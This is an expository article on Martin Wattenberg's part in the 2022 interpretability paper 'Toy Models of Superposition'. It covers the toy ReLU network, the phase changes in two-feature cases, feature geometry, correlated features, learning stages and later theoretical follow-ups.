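# Martin Wattenberg's contribution to "Toy Models of Superposition"

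## The paper, its toy network and what Wattenberg is credited with

A neural network holds information about its input as lists of numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can store more separate properties of the input than there are numbers in the list. Anthropic, an AI company, published the paper on 14 September 2022, with Harvard as the second affiliation. Martin Wattenberg, a mathematician by training and then a fairly new professor at Harvard, is one of its sixteen authors and one of the five starred as a "Core Research Contributor".

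At the end of the paper, the team credits Wattenberg with introducing a theoretical version of the toy network in which one can compute the exact loss, or training error, for a chosen setting of the weights. By the team's account, he also made the first investigation of how the network arranges correlated features, and he discovered that learning can proceed as a series of geometric transformations, in which the stored features move from one arrangement to another. Independently of the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, he noticed the value of studying the simplest case, two features squeezed into one dimension. He also drafted some sections of the text.

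### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

"Toy Models of Superposition" is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a unit that outputs one number. In an ideal image classifier, each neuron would fire for only one thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout, and a researcher could understand the network one neuron at a time. Some neurons in real classifiers behave like this, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match a clean feature.

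Polysemantic neurons are a practical obstacle to reverse engineering a network. Nobody can keep a whole network in mind at once, so researchers have to split it into pieces that make sense on their own, which a polysemantic neuron does not.

The team calls the right pieces features, and considered three definitions of the word. If any function of the input is a feature, then a mixture of "cat" and "car" counts as much as "cat" does. If only concepts that people understand are features, the definition excludes anything that a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may have found in chemistry before any chemist did. The team mostly used the third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. The toy network avoids the problem of definition because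 the researchers make its features themselves.

The hypothesis also needs the idea that a feature is a direction. The state of a network layer with *m* neurons at any moment is a point in *m*-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. On this view, a feature is a direction in that space, and when several features are active, the state is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". A feature need not lie along a neuron's axis. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

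According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network has more useful features to represent than it has neurons. The network therefore gives the features directions that are not all at right angles. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Some neurons then have to help represent several features, so they look polysemantic when inspected individually.

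When the directions of two features overlap, they interfere, so activity in one looks like faint activity in the other. Whether superposition is still worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If features are sparse, meaning that each is almost always zero, two overlapping features will seldom be active at the same time, and the false signals that remain tend to be small enough for a nonlinear function to filter out. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, relies on a related fact. One generally cannot recover a long vector from a shorter projection of it, but one often can if most of its entries are known to be zero. Elhage and colleagues also found that a network can compute with features while they are in superposition, at least in limited cases such as taking absolute values. This led them to hypothesize that the networks people train may be noisy simulations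 of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

These ideas were not new, as the team acknowledged. Earlier interpretability papers had proposed superposition, and neuroscientists had long discussed related codes in the brain. But the team could not find an unambiguous demonstration that superposition happens in a neural network. Such a demonstration is hard to produce in a real language model because nobody has a list of the true features to check an interpretation against, so the team used a toy network.

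### How the toy network works

The network is trained to compress a vector *x* into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. Each of the *n* entries in *x* is one feature. The researchers generate these vectors at random, setting each entry to zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise drawing it uniformly from between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability 1 − *S*, its density.

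Elhage and colleagues built three assumptions about the real world into this data. First, most features are rare. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, for example, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Second, there are far more features worth representing than neurons to represent them. Third, features differ in usefulness, so each feature *i* has an importance *I*ᵢ. A floppy-ear detector helps a great deal in a classifier that tells dog breeds apart, while other features barely help.

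A matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns then compresses the input to *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*:

h = Wx

Column *i* of this matrix, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction the network gives to feature *i*. The network stores the feature if the column's length is near 1 and has dropped it if the length is near 0. Most of what the paper reports, including Wattenberg's part, concerns where these columns end up after training.

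To get the features back, the network multiplies *h* by the same matrix turned on its side, *W*ᵀ. In effect it reads each feature by measuring how far *h* extends along that feature's own direction. It could have used a separate matrix for the way back, but sharing one removes any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Next it adds a bias *b*, one adjustable constant per feature. For a feature that the network has dropped, the bias can supply the average value as a best guess. For a stored feature, a slightly negative bias can cancel weak interference. The last step is the ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The whole network, which the team calls the ReLU output model, is

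x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the rebuilt vector *x*′ resemble *x*. The measure of failure is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance and added up over all the inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The team trained a second network for comparison, identical except that it lacks the ReLU. This linear model can do no better than store the *m* most valuable directions and discard the rest, much as principal component analysis does, and it never benefits from superposition. Anything the first network does beyond this is therefore due to the ReLU.

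A small calculation shows why the ReLU matters. Two features can share one dimension by pointing opposite ways, so that *W* = [1, −1], with the bias at zero. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is off, the compressed number is 0.8, and multiplying back gives 0.8 and −0.8. Without a ReLU, the −0.8 is a large error. With one, it becomes zero and the reconstruction is perfect. But if the second feature is also active, at 0.5, the compressed number is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the network returns 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. The paper calls this arrangement an antipodal pair, and it works as long as the two features are not active at the same time.

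### Five features in two dimensions

The paper opens with a small network that represents five features of differing importance in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained the network at several levels of sparsity and plotted the five columns of *W* as arrows.

With dense features, which are active all the time, the network behaves like the linear model. It represents the two most important features as perpendicular arrows, each with its own dimension, and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, the network stores four features as two antipodal pairs at right angles to each other, and drops only the least important. Each feature is now active a fifth of the time, so both features in a pair are active on just 4% of inputs, assuming they are independent. At 90% sparsity, all five features fit, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

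The pentagon produces positive false readings, which the antipodal pairs avoid. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so with arrows of length 1 a fully active feature adds a false reading of about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours. The ReLU alone does not remove these readings because they are positive. A negative bias can remove them, but it also weakens the true reading, which the network partly restores by lengthening the arrows. Whether the network represents a fifth feature despite these drawbacks depends on how rarely the features occur.

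The same pattern appears in larger models. With 20 features, five dimensions and each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, the linear model stored only the top five features, however sparse the data were. The ReLU model did the same on dense data, but it stored more features as the team raised the sparsity. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only later. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result.

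Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reproduced these basic results with their own code, written from the description in an early draft. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from them to real networks. The toy network shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training on sparse data, but not how much of it a language model contains.

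### How the team divided the work

Chris Olah, the Anthropic researcher who was the paper's corresponding author, proposed the toy network, and Nelson Elhage ran the basic experiments showing that it stores extra features. Wattenberg's contributions begin with the next questions, which are when superposition sets in and what form it takes.

Wattenberg worked with Olah on the first of these. Olah, with help from Elhage, ran the experiments that map out when a network ignores a feature, stores it in superposition or gives it a dimension of its own. Their results could be compared with Wattenberg's theoretical model, which calculates losses from a formula instead of a training run. Kaplan contributed another part of the theory, which was to split the loss by how many features are active at once. The team says the theory in general came from conversations among all the authors, and lists Wattenberg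 among the thirteen who contributed most to them.

In the work on geometry, Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer found the regular shapes that appear when all features are alike, and Olah contributed the measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets. Wattenberg began the study of features that are not alike, concentrating on correlation, and Olah then extended it to differences in importance and sparsity. In the study of training, Elhage discovered, with Schiefer and Olah, that the loss can fall in sudden jumps, and Wattenberg alone made the finding about geometric transformations. He is not named in the credits for other parts of the paper. Olah and Catherine Olsson found the evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, and Elhage and Olah worked on computing with features in superposition. Nor is Wattenberg listed among the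 people who shaped the argument about what superposition means for AI safety.

Olah wrote most of the text. Elhage and colleagues name Wattenberg as one of four others who drafted sections, but do not say which ones. The author list gives the affiliations "Anthropic, Harvard" without matching them to people. Wattenberg held a Harvard post at the time, so "Harvard" probably refers to him.

### Wattenberg's route to the paper

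The problems Wattenberg took on suit his background. In *About Me*, he lists a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley with a focus on dynamical systems, the study of how a state changes over time under a fixed rule. Training a network is such a process, in which the weights are the state and each training step applies the rule.

He became known, however, for data visualization. At IBM he and his long-time collaborator Fernanda Viégas led the laboratory that built Many Eyes, a public website for making charts, and the two later worked together at Google. Despite this background, the credit for the paper's many diagrams goes mainly to Olah, with help from Tristan Hume, Elhage and Olsson.

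At Google he had already studied networks in terms of directions and shapes. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Wattenberg, Martin*, includes a 2018 paper with Been Kim and others on concept activation vectors, known as TCAV. The method represents a human-understandable concept, such as "striped", as a direction in a network's internal space and tests how much the network's answers depend on it. A 2019 paper with Emily Reif and others examined the geometry of BERT, a Google language model. "Toy Models of Superposition" examines the closely related question of how a network arranges its features when it has too few dimensions.

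Harvard hired Wattenberg and Viégas as professors of computer science, and he was to start in autumn 2021, a year before the paper appeared. In the engineering school's announcement, *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, he called the mystery of how deep learning systems work "a very basic scientific problem". Both planned to keep a connection with the Google research group they led. Wattenberg's online biography lists a Harvard professorship and a part-time position at Google DeepMind. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box*, published in February 2026, presented him as a creator of a project from Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab, which he and Viégas lead.

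## When a network stores extra features, and the shapes they form

To find out when superposition gives the lowest loss, Wattenberg wrote down the few sensible settings of the weights and computed the exact loss of each. Elhage and colleagues call the result a "toy model of the toy model". They applied it first to two features and one dimension, the smallest case with more features than dimensions.

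### Two features in one dimension

With one dimension, *W* is a pair of numbers with three natural settings. W = [1, 0] stores the main feature and drops the extra one. W = [0, 1] does the reverse. W = [1, −1] stores both as an antipodal pair.

Suppose that each of the two features is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The main feature has importance 1, and the extra feature has importance *I* ≤ 1. Suppose also that the network outputs the average value of any feature it drops, and that the antipodal pair has a bias of zero. Other biases would shift the figures slightly.

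If the network drops the extra feature, it reconstructs the main one perfectly, so the whole loss comes from guessing. A feature's average value is p/2, and the average of its square is p/3. Guessing p/2 every time leaves an expected squared error equal to the feature's variance, so the loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4)

Dropping the main feature gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. When *I* is at most 1, this is never less than the loss from dropping the extra feature, so W = [0, 1] can be ignored.

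The antipodal pair fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Both readings are then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the loss is

(1 + I)p²/6

When the features are equally important, the two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and superposition gives the lower loss below that density. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives a loss of about 0.031, and the antipodal pair gives about 0.0033, roughly a ninth as much. A less important feature has to be rarer for storing it to reduce the loss. In general, the losses are equal at p = 4I/(2 + 5I), so if the extra feature is a tenth as important as the main one, superposition gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16.

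Sparsity favours superposition because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to *p*, while the loss from sharing a dimension shrinks in proportion to p². Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, derive both losses in a more general form, which reduces to the expressions above for equally important features with values between 0 and 1. They conclude that when features are independent and rarely active, a network that gives each stored feature its own dimension can always reduce its loss by adding one more feature, pointing in the opposite direction to one it already stores.

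### Why the switch is abrupt

The best loss is the lower of the two curves at each point, so it has a kink where they cross. For equally important features, its slope drops from about 0.38 to about 0.05 as *p* rises through 4/7. At the same point, the best weight for the extra feature jumps from −1 to 0. Physicists call a change with this kind of kink, such as the freezing of water, first-order. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous switch, though physicists often reserve the term for systems of unlimited size.

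To see whether trained networks behave the same way, Olah varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both features from 1 down to 0.01. He trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map has the same three regions as the theoretical one, one for each setting of the weights. According to the formulas above, all three regions meet at I = 1 and p = 4/7, but the map of trained networks is blurred around that point.

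Tom McGrath of DeepMind explained the blur in a comment the team published with the paper. He solved the two-feature case for every possible pair of weights, not just Wattenberg's three settings, though without a bias. The best weights often resemble one of those settings but need not equal it, and in places they shift smoothly from one towards another as sparsity changes.

McGrath also found a solution that the team had not expected. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 0.71, so the features point the same way and the network returns their average for each. He called this the "confused feature" regime. It depends on the network having no bias. For equally important features, returning the average gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. Without a bias the network cannot output the mean, so dropping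 a feature gives a loss of p/3 and returning the average is better.

Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, analyzed the same bias-free case for equally important features and also found a first-order transition. He put the switch between the confused solution and the antipodal pair at a sparsity of 0.418, or a density of 0.582. This density is slightly higher than the 0.571 of the simpler calculation because he let the antipodal arrows take their best length, which is about 1.06 at the switch, instead of fixing it at 1.

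The switch is more general than the location of its borders. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Some activation functions seem to produce more polysemantic neurons than others.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, comparing four arrangements. The network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the other two, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. An antipodal pair adds p²/6 times the combined importance of its members to the loss, so the loss from pairing is lowest when the two least important features are paired. The extra feature therefore shares a dimension if it matters less than the others and gets its own if it matters more. Again, the theoretical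 and trained diagrams both show sharp borders. The theory leaves out one possible arrangement, in which all three features form a triangle in the plane.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Triangles and more elaborate shapes appear when many features have to share few dimensions. Elhage and Schiefer gave the network 400 independent features, equally important and equally sparse, but only 30 dimensions. The squared lengths of all the columns add up to roughly the number of stored features, because only stored features have columns much longer than zero. Dividing 30 by that sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

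As the data become sparser, this ratio falls unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2 the network stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs, and it keeps this arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

An average can hide differences between features, so Olah defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of feature *i*'s column, which measures how fully the network stores the feature. In the denominator, Ŵᵢ is the same column rescaled to length 1. The sum measures how far all the features, including *i* itself, extend along that direction, and so how many features share it. A feature at right angles to all the others has dimensionality 1. The features' dimensionalities cluster at a handful of fractions, each matching a regular arrangement. The table shows the calculation of these fractions for arrows of length 1.

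| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.111 + 2 × 0.019 + 2 × 0.648 = 8/3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism has two parallel square faces, one rotated 45 degrees from the other. The overlaps in the table are for an antiprism whose height makes its eight corners cover the three dimensions evenly.

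In every row, the dimensionality equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that the features' dimensionalities seem to add up to the number of dimensions when the network packs the features efficiently. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a reason in another comment. When the arrows are evenly spread, a feature's dimensionality is roughly the same as its leverage score, a standard measure in linear algebra of how much one vector contributes to a set. Leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions the set spans.

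Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar plots of feature dimensionality "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, got results from very small networks that were consistent with these. Tom Henighan and Olah later found that the clustering often becomes sharper when more features share the available space and when training runs longer.

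### Why these shapes

Several of the shapes are known solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on the surface of a sphere settle when they all repel one another. The connection comes from Kaplan's step of splitting the loss by the number of active features. When data are very sparse, the inputs that matter most are those with exactly one active feature. If feature *i* is fully active, the false reading it produces for feature *j* is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ). For a fixed number of equally important features, with arrows of length 1 and no bias, the only part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is

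Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², added up over all pairs with i ≠ j

Each term acts like a repulsion between two points on a sphere. Unlike the repulsion between electrons, it is zero when the two arrows are at least 90 degrees apart, because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

This probably helps to explain why the network keeps using antipodal pairs for so long. In *m* dimensions, at most 2*m* arrows can be at least 90 degrees apart, and *m* perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that limit. A network with 30 dimensions can therefore store 60 features with no interference on inputs with a single active feature. With more than 60 features, some must produce positive false readings, as neighbouring corners of a pentagon do.

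It is less obvious why a network with 30 dimensions forms shapes that fit in two or three. Elhage and colleagues found a clue in the Thomson solutions that are not fully regular. Five electrons on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5, but the network's features don't cluster at that value. Some are at 2/3 and others at 1/2, which fits a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair along the perpendicular axis. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid splits into a pentagon and an antipodal pair.

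A tegum product is a shape built from smaller ones in perpendicular spaces. Features in different smaller shapes cannot interfere with each other, which limits how many false readings can add up on one feature when several others are active. The team suggested that the network may favour such arrangements for this reason. They also suspected that the best arrangements in many dimensions are often tegum products of one-, two- or three-dimensional shapes.

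### A pentagon that snaps

Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so the team tested what happens when one differs. They started with five equally important features stored in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, whose arrows form a regular pentagon. Then they varied how often one feature was active. The other four arrows moved away from that feature's arrow when it became more common and toward it when it became rarer.

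The pentagon bends in this way until the odd feature is about 2.5 times as rare as the others. Beyond that, the best arrangement is two antipodal pairs at right angles, and the network stops storing the rare feature.

As in the two-feature case, pentagons and pairs each have their own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where the curves cross, which makes this another first-order transition. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, has trouble moving from one shape to another and often ends in the worse one, so the team trained each network several times and kept the best result. They also used the worse results as evidence, plotting them to trace each curve past the point where its shape stopped being the best.

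### How far the geometry generalises

Some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy network. Three theoretical papers from 2026 make it easier to tell which parts are more general, although all three are about versions of the same small network.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 networks with 16 to 512 dimensions on 1,024 equally important features, with sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The feature dimensionalities consistently added up to about the number of dimensions, so the networks left almost no capacity unused.

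They then proved that if the dimensionalities add up to exactly *m*, the features must fall into groups that occupy perpendicular spaces, with the arrows of each group covering its space evenly. A feature's dimensionality can never exceed its leverage score, and the leverage scores also add up to *m*, so each dimensionality must equal its feature's leverage score. That equality holds only when the features are grouped this way. An even covering of this kind is called a tight frame, and every arrangement in the table is one.

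The theorem explains the perpendicular groups but does not by itself distinguish polygons and polyhedra from other arrangements. Under the theorem, thirty antipodal pairs of equal-length arrows count as a single group, as would any other 60 arrows of equal length that cover 30 dimensions evenly. Ivanov and colleagues tell these arrangements apart with a further test based on the symmetries of the overlaps. The trained networks also meet the theorem's condition only approximately, and in the sparsest runs a few features spread over several groups.

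*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an arrangement works, rather than whether training produces it. It treats each feature as on or off and gives conditions under which the network's output is positive for exactly the features that are on. For arrows that form a nearly tight frame with small overlaps, this happens with high probability even when the expected number of active features is of order m/log n. If the output must be correct for every possible combination, the guarantee covers only about √m active features, for tight frames in which all pairs of arrows overlap by the same amount, ignoring sign.

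The triangle and the tetrahedron have such equal overlaps, while the pentagon and the square antiprism do not. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the weights learned in the 2022 experiments sometimes resemble these frames. Their theorems show that the frames would work well for the network, but do not show that training finds them.

Guo and colleagues studied much larger networks, with 10,000 equally common features of which 50 were active on average. When the network had few dimensions, it stored some features as arrows of similar length and gave the rest arrows of almost no length, even though the features were all alike. As the number of dimensions, or width, grew, the stored group expanded until it included every feature. The critical width at which this happens grows as E log(n/E), where *E* is the average number of active features and *n* is the total number. For 50 active features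 out of 10,000, that is about 265 dimensions, multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the features' values vary.

Guo and colleagues describe this transition as continuous because the fraction of features that the network stores changes smoothly. This is consistent with the abrupt switches in the two-feature case, since below the critical width each feature is still either stored or dropped, with hardly any in between. Below that width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and adding dimensions reduces it only slowly. Above it, most of the loss comes from interference, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

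Guo and colleagues' theory treats interference as random noise and ignores the exact angles between arrows, yet its predictions come close to the losses of the trained networks. This suggests that in large networks it matters little for the loss which polygons and polyhedra form, and that the Toy Models team was right to be cautious about them. The behaviour of the uneven pentagon carries over better. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the common ones took up more of the dimensions, and the rare ones were the last to be represented.

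## Correlated features and the stages of learning

The shapes described so far come from features that occur independently, but real features are often correlated. A photograph that contains fur probably contains ears and eyes too, and is less likely to contain a row of office windows. Wattenberg began the team's work on such correlations, and his finding about how training proceeds comes from a network trained on correlated features.

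Elhage and colleagues also had a practical reason to study correlation. If each network grouped features at random in its polysemantic neurons, researchers could detect those neurons by training a second network and checking which groupings failed to recur. This check would fail if correlations in the data led both networks to group features the same way.

### Which features share a dimension

In a correlated feature set, all the features are active or inactive together. The set is active with probability *p*, the density. When it is active, each feature gets its own random value between 0 and 1.

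An anticorrelated set has at most one active feature. The whole set is again inactive with probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise the researchers pick one feature at random, give it a value between 0 and 1, and leave the rest at zero.

The first experiments used two dimensions and four features, grouped in two sets of two. The two features of each set ended up at right angles when the sets were correlated, and pointed in opposite directions when the sets were anticorrelated.

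The loss from antipodal pairs explains both results. An antipodal pair makes errors only when both its features are active, and its average loss is then 1/3 if the features are equally important and there is no bias. Two features from different correlated sets are both active with probability *p*², so pairing them causes a loss of *p*²/3. For two features from the same set, the probability is *p* and the loss is *p*/3, which is ten times as large at a density of 0.1. Pairing two anticorrelated features causes no loss at any density.

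With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the six arrows form a hexagon with partners side by side, because there is no room for every feature to be at right angles to its partner and opposite a feature from another pair. Elhage and colleagues note that the network does not arrange six independent features this way.

A calculation with arrows of length 1 suggests why the hexagon suits correlated pairs. Neighbouring arrows are 60 degrees apart, so each active feature adds half its value to its partner's reading, or 0.25 on average. A negative bias can cancel that average and does no harm when the features are inactive. If partners were more than 90 degrees apart, they would reduce each other's readings. Correcting that would take a positive bias, which would make every feature look slightly active even when inactive.

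Partners also interfere less with the other features. The next arrow around the hexagon is 60 degrees from one partner and 120 degrees from the other, so it receives plus half of one partner's value and minus half of the other's. These roughly cancel when the partners are active together. Independent features are usually active alone, so nothing cancels their interference.

A larger network had ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features. The features within each set were almost at right angles, so together they formed a nearly complete set of axes for the whole space, which the team calls a local almost-orthogonal basis. The network as a whole was in superposition, because it represented 20 features in ten dimensions, but nearly all the interference was between the two sets.

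If real networks do the same, researchers could sometimes ignore superposition. On inputs that activate only one correlated set, the active features would hardly interfere, and simple methods such as principal component analysis would be safe to use. The team raised this possibility but did not test it on a real network.

### When correlated features merge

If the network lacks room even to arrange correlated features side by side, it merges them. It stores their principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and discards the difference between them.

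In one simple case, two features are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1, and the network has one dimension and no bias. If the network stores only the first feature, it returns zero for the second, and the loss is p/3. Storing both features as an antipodal pair gives the same loss.

To store the principal component, the network sets both weights to 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the features have values *a* and *b*, it returns their average, (a + b)/2, for each. Each output is off by half the difference between *a* and *b*. The average of (a − b)² is 1/6, so each squared error averages 1/24, and the total loss is p/12. Merging the features therefore produces a quarter of the loss that dropping one does.

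These are the same weights as in McGrath's "confused feature" solution, which a bias made unnecessary for independent features. When features are always active together, merging them is better than dropping one, even with a bias. The bias lowers the loss from dropping a feature to p/3 − p²/4, but at any density p below 1 this is still more than the p/12 loss from merging.

Elhage and colleagues returned to the three correlated pairs in two dimensions and varied their density to see when merging begins. The pairs merged one at a time as the features became more common. The densities at which they merged are approximate.

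| Density | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No pairs merged; six arrows in a hexagon |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

Merging loses the detail within a pair, but it leaves the network fewer directions to fit. This probably explains the effect of density. When features are common, two pairs are active at once more often, so interference between pairs matters more. Merging and superposition can also occur together, because a network that has merged all three pairs still has three combined features to fit into two dimensions.

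### Learning as a series of transformations

The training result credited to Wattenberg concerns six features, divided into two correlated sets of three, in a three-dimensional space. With only three dimensions, the researchers could plot the arrows directly and watch them move. The loss curve had distinct stages, each corresponding to a simple geometric transformation of the arrows.

Early in training, the network reaches a solution close to principal component analysis. The strongest components of these data are the combined activity of each set, so the arrows within a set point in similar directions. At this stage, the network encodes which set is active but little about the individual values. The arrows within each set then split apart.

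Training often ends with the six arrows pointing to the corners of an octahedron. They form three perpendicular pairs of opposite arrows. Each pair contains one feature from each set, so the three features in a set are at right angles to one another, as in the larger network with two sets of ten. One set lies at the corners of a triangular face, and the other set lies at the corners of the opposite face.

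The octahedron reconstructs the input perfectly unless both sets are active, and with no bias its loss is p². The best linear solution has three dimensions for six features and a loss of p/4. The octahedron therefore has the lower loss at any density p below 1/4, but the network reaches it only after passing through something close to the linear solution.

Elhage and colleagues describe the octahedron as a strong attractor, a state that many different runs move towards, but the runs diverge after the early stages. Sometimes the arrows move directly into an antiprism, in which the two sets form triangles twisted relative to each other, and sometimes they first form antipodal pairs. The team supposed that the route depends on which shape the arrows are closest to when the runs diverge.

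Earlier theoretical work had found similar behaviour in two-layer networks, which tend to learn a linear approximation of a task first, and in networks trained on hierarchically grouped features, whose vectors split apart much as those in Wattenberg's networks did. Wattenberg's result also shows the shapes that the groups form, in addition to the branching that the work on hierarchies had described.

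Elhage made a separate discovery about sudden drops in the loss of networks with many independent, equally important features. The team tracked each feature's dimensionality, and in the run they show, all the features finish in antipodal pairs. During training, some features jump from one dimensionality to another and swap places, and the loss drops suddenly each time, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The team called these "energy level" jumps and suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see.

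The team called the work behind both findings a brief detour and left a detailed investigation to others. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied the stages of learning for six features in two dimensions, without correlated sets. In one run, the arrows settled for a time into four-sided arrangements before forming a pentagon, and the loss dropped at each change. The study also estimated the complexity of each solution, using a quantity called the local learning coefficient. During training, the network moved from simple solutions with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. This supports the idea that training moves between recognisable shapes, though it does not test Wattenberg's correlated case.

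### Correlations in real text

The 2022 experiments used a very simple kind of correlation, in which features belong to small, separate sets. Words in real text are correlated in more complicated ways. For example, "December" often appears near both "Christmas" and "January", and each of those words often appears near others as well.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the ReLU output model on word occurrences in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input represented 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appeared and a 0 for each that did not. The researchers therefore knew the true features, as in the original toy network, but the correlations between them came from real writing.

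They split the network's reading of each feature into two parts:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features. This interference is noise that the network has to filter out when the features are independent, but it can carry information when they are correlated. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be too, so an arrow for "December" that points partly towards "Christmas" can improve the reconstruction.

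Words associated with the Beatles show the effect. The network reconstructs "Beatles" or a band member's surname very poorly when that word is its only input, but on ordinary text it accounts for more than half of the variation in whether each of these words appears. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test samples that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppress a false reading when related words appear without "Beatles".

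This use of interference produces different arrangements from the polygons and polyhedra of independent features. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports, verbs and proper names. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the arrows for the twelve months formed a circle when Prieto and colleagues plotted them along their two main directions of variation. The circle was already present in the data, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. Researchers had found similar clusters and circles in language models, which the standard picture of superposition did not explain.

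Prieto and colleagues argue that the 2022 experiments missed these arrangements because every principal component in the paired data carried substantial variation. A network that stored only a few components therefore merged the features of a pair into a single point. In real text, a relatively small number of components shared by many words capture much of the variation, so a network can store those components and still give each word its own position among related words.

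A tight bottleneck, meaning few dimensions relative to the number of features, favours this solution. So does weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. The squared lengths of the arrows add up to roughly the number of features if the network stores each feature separately, but only to *m* if it stores the *m* main components. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200, so weight decay strongly favours storing the main components. In the experiments, the clusters of words weakened as the number of dimensions rose from 200 to 800, and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

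Prieto and colleagues connected these results to the earlier shapes in a smaller test, training networks on twelve artificial features with circular correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave every feature its own dimension.

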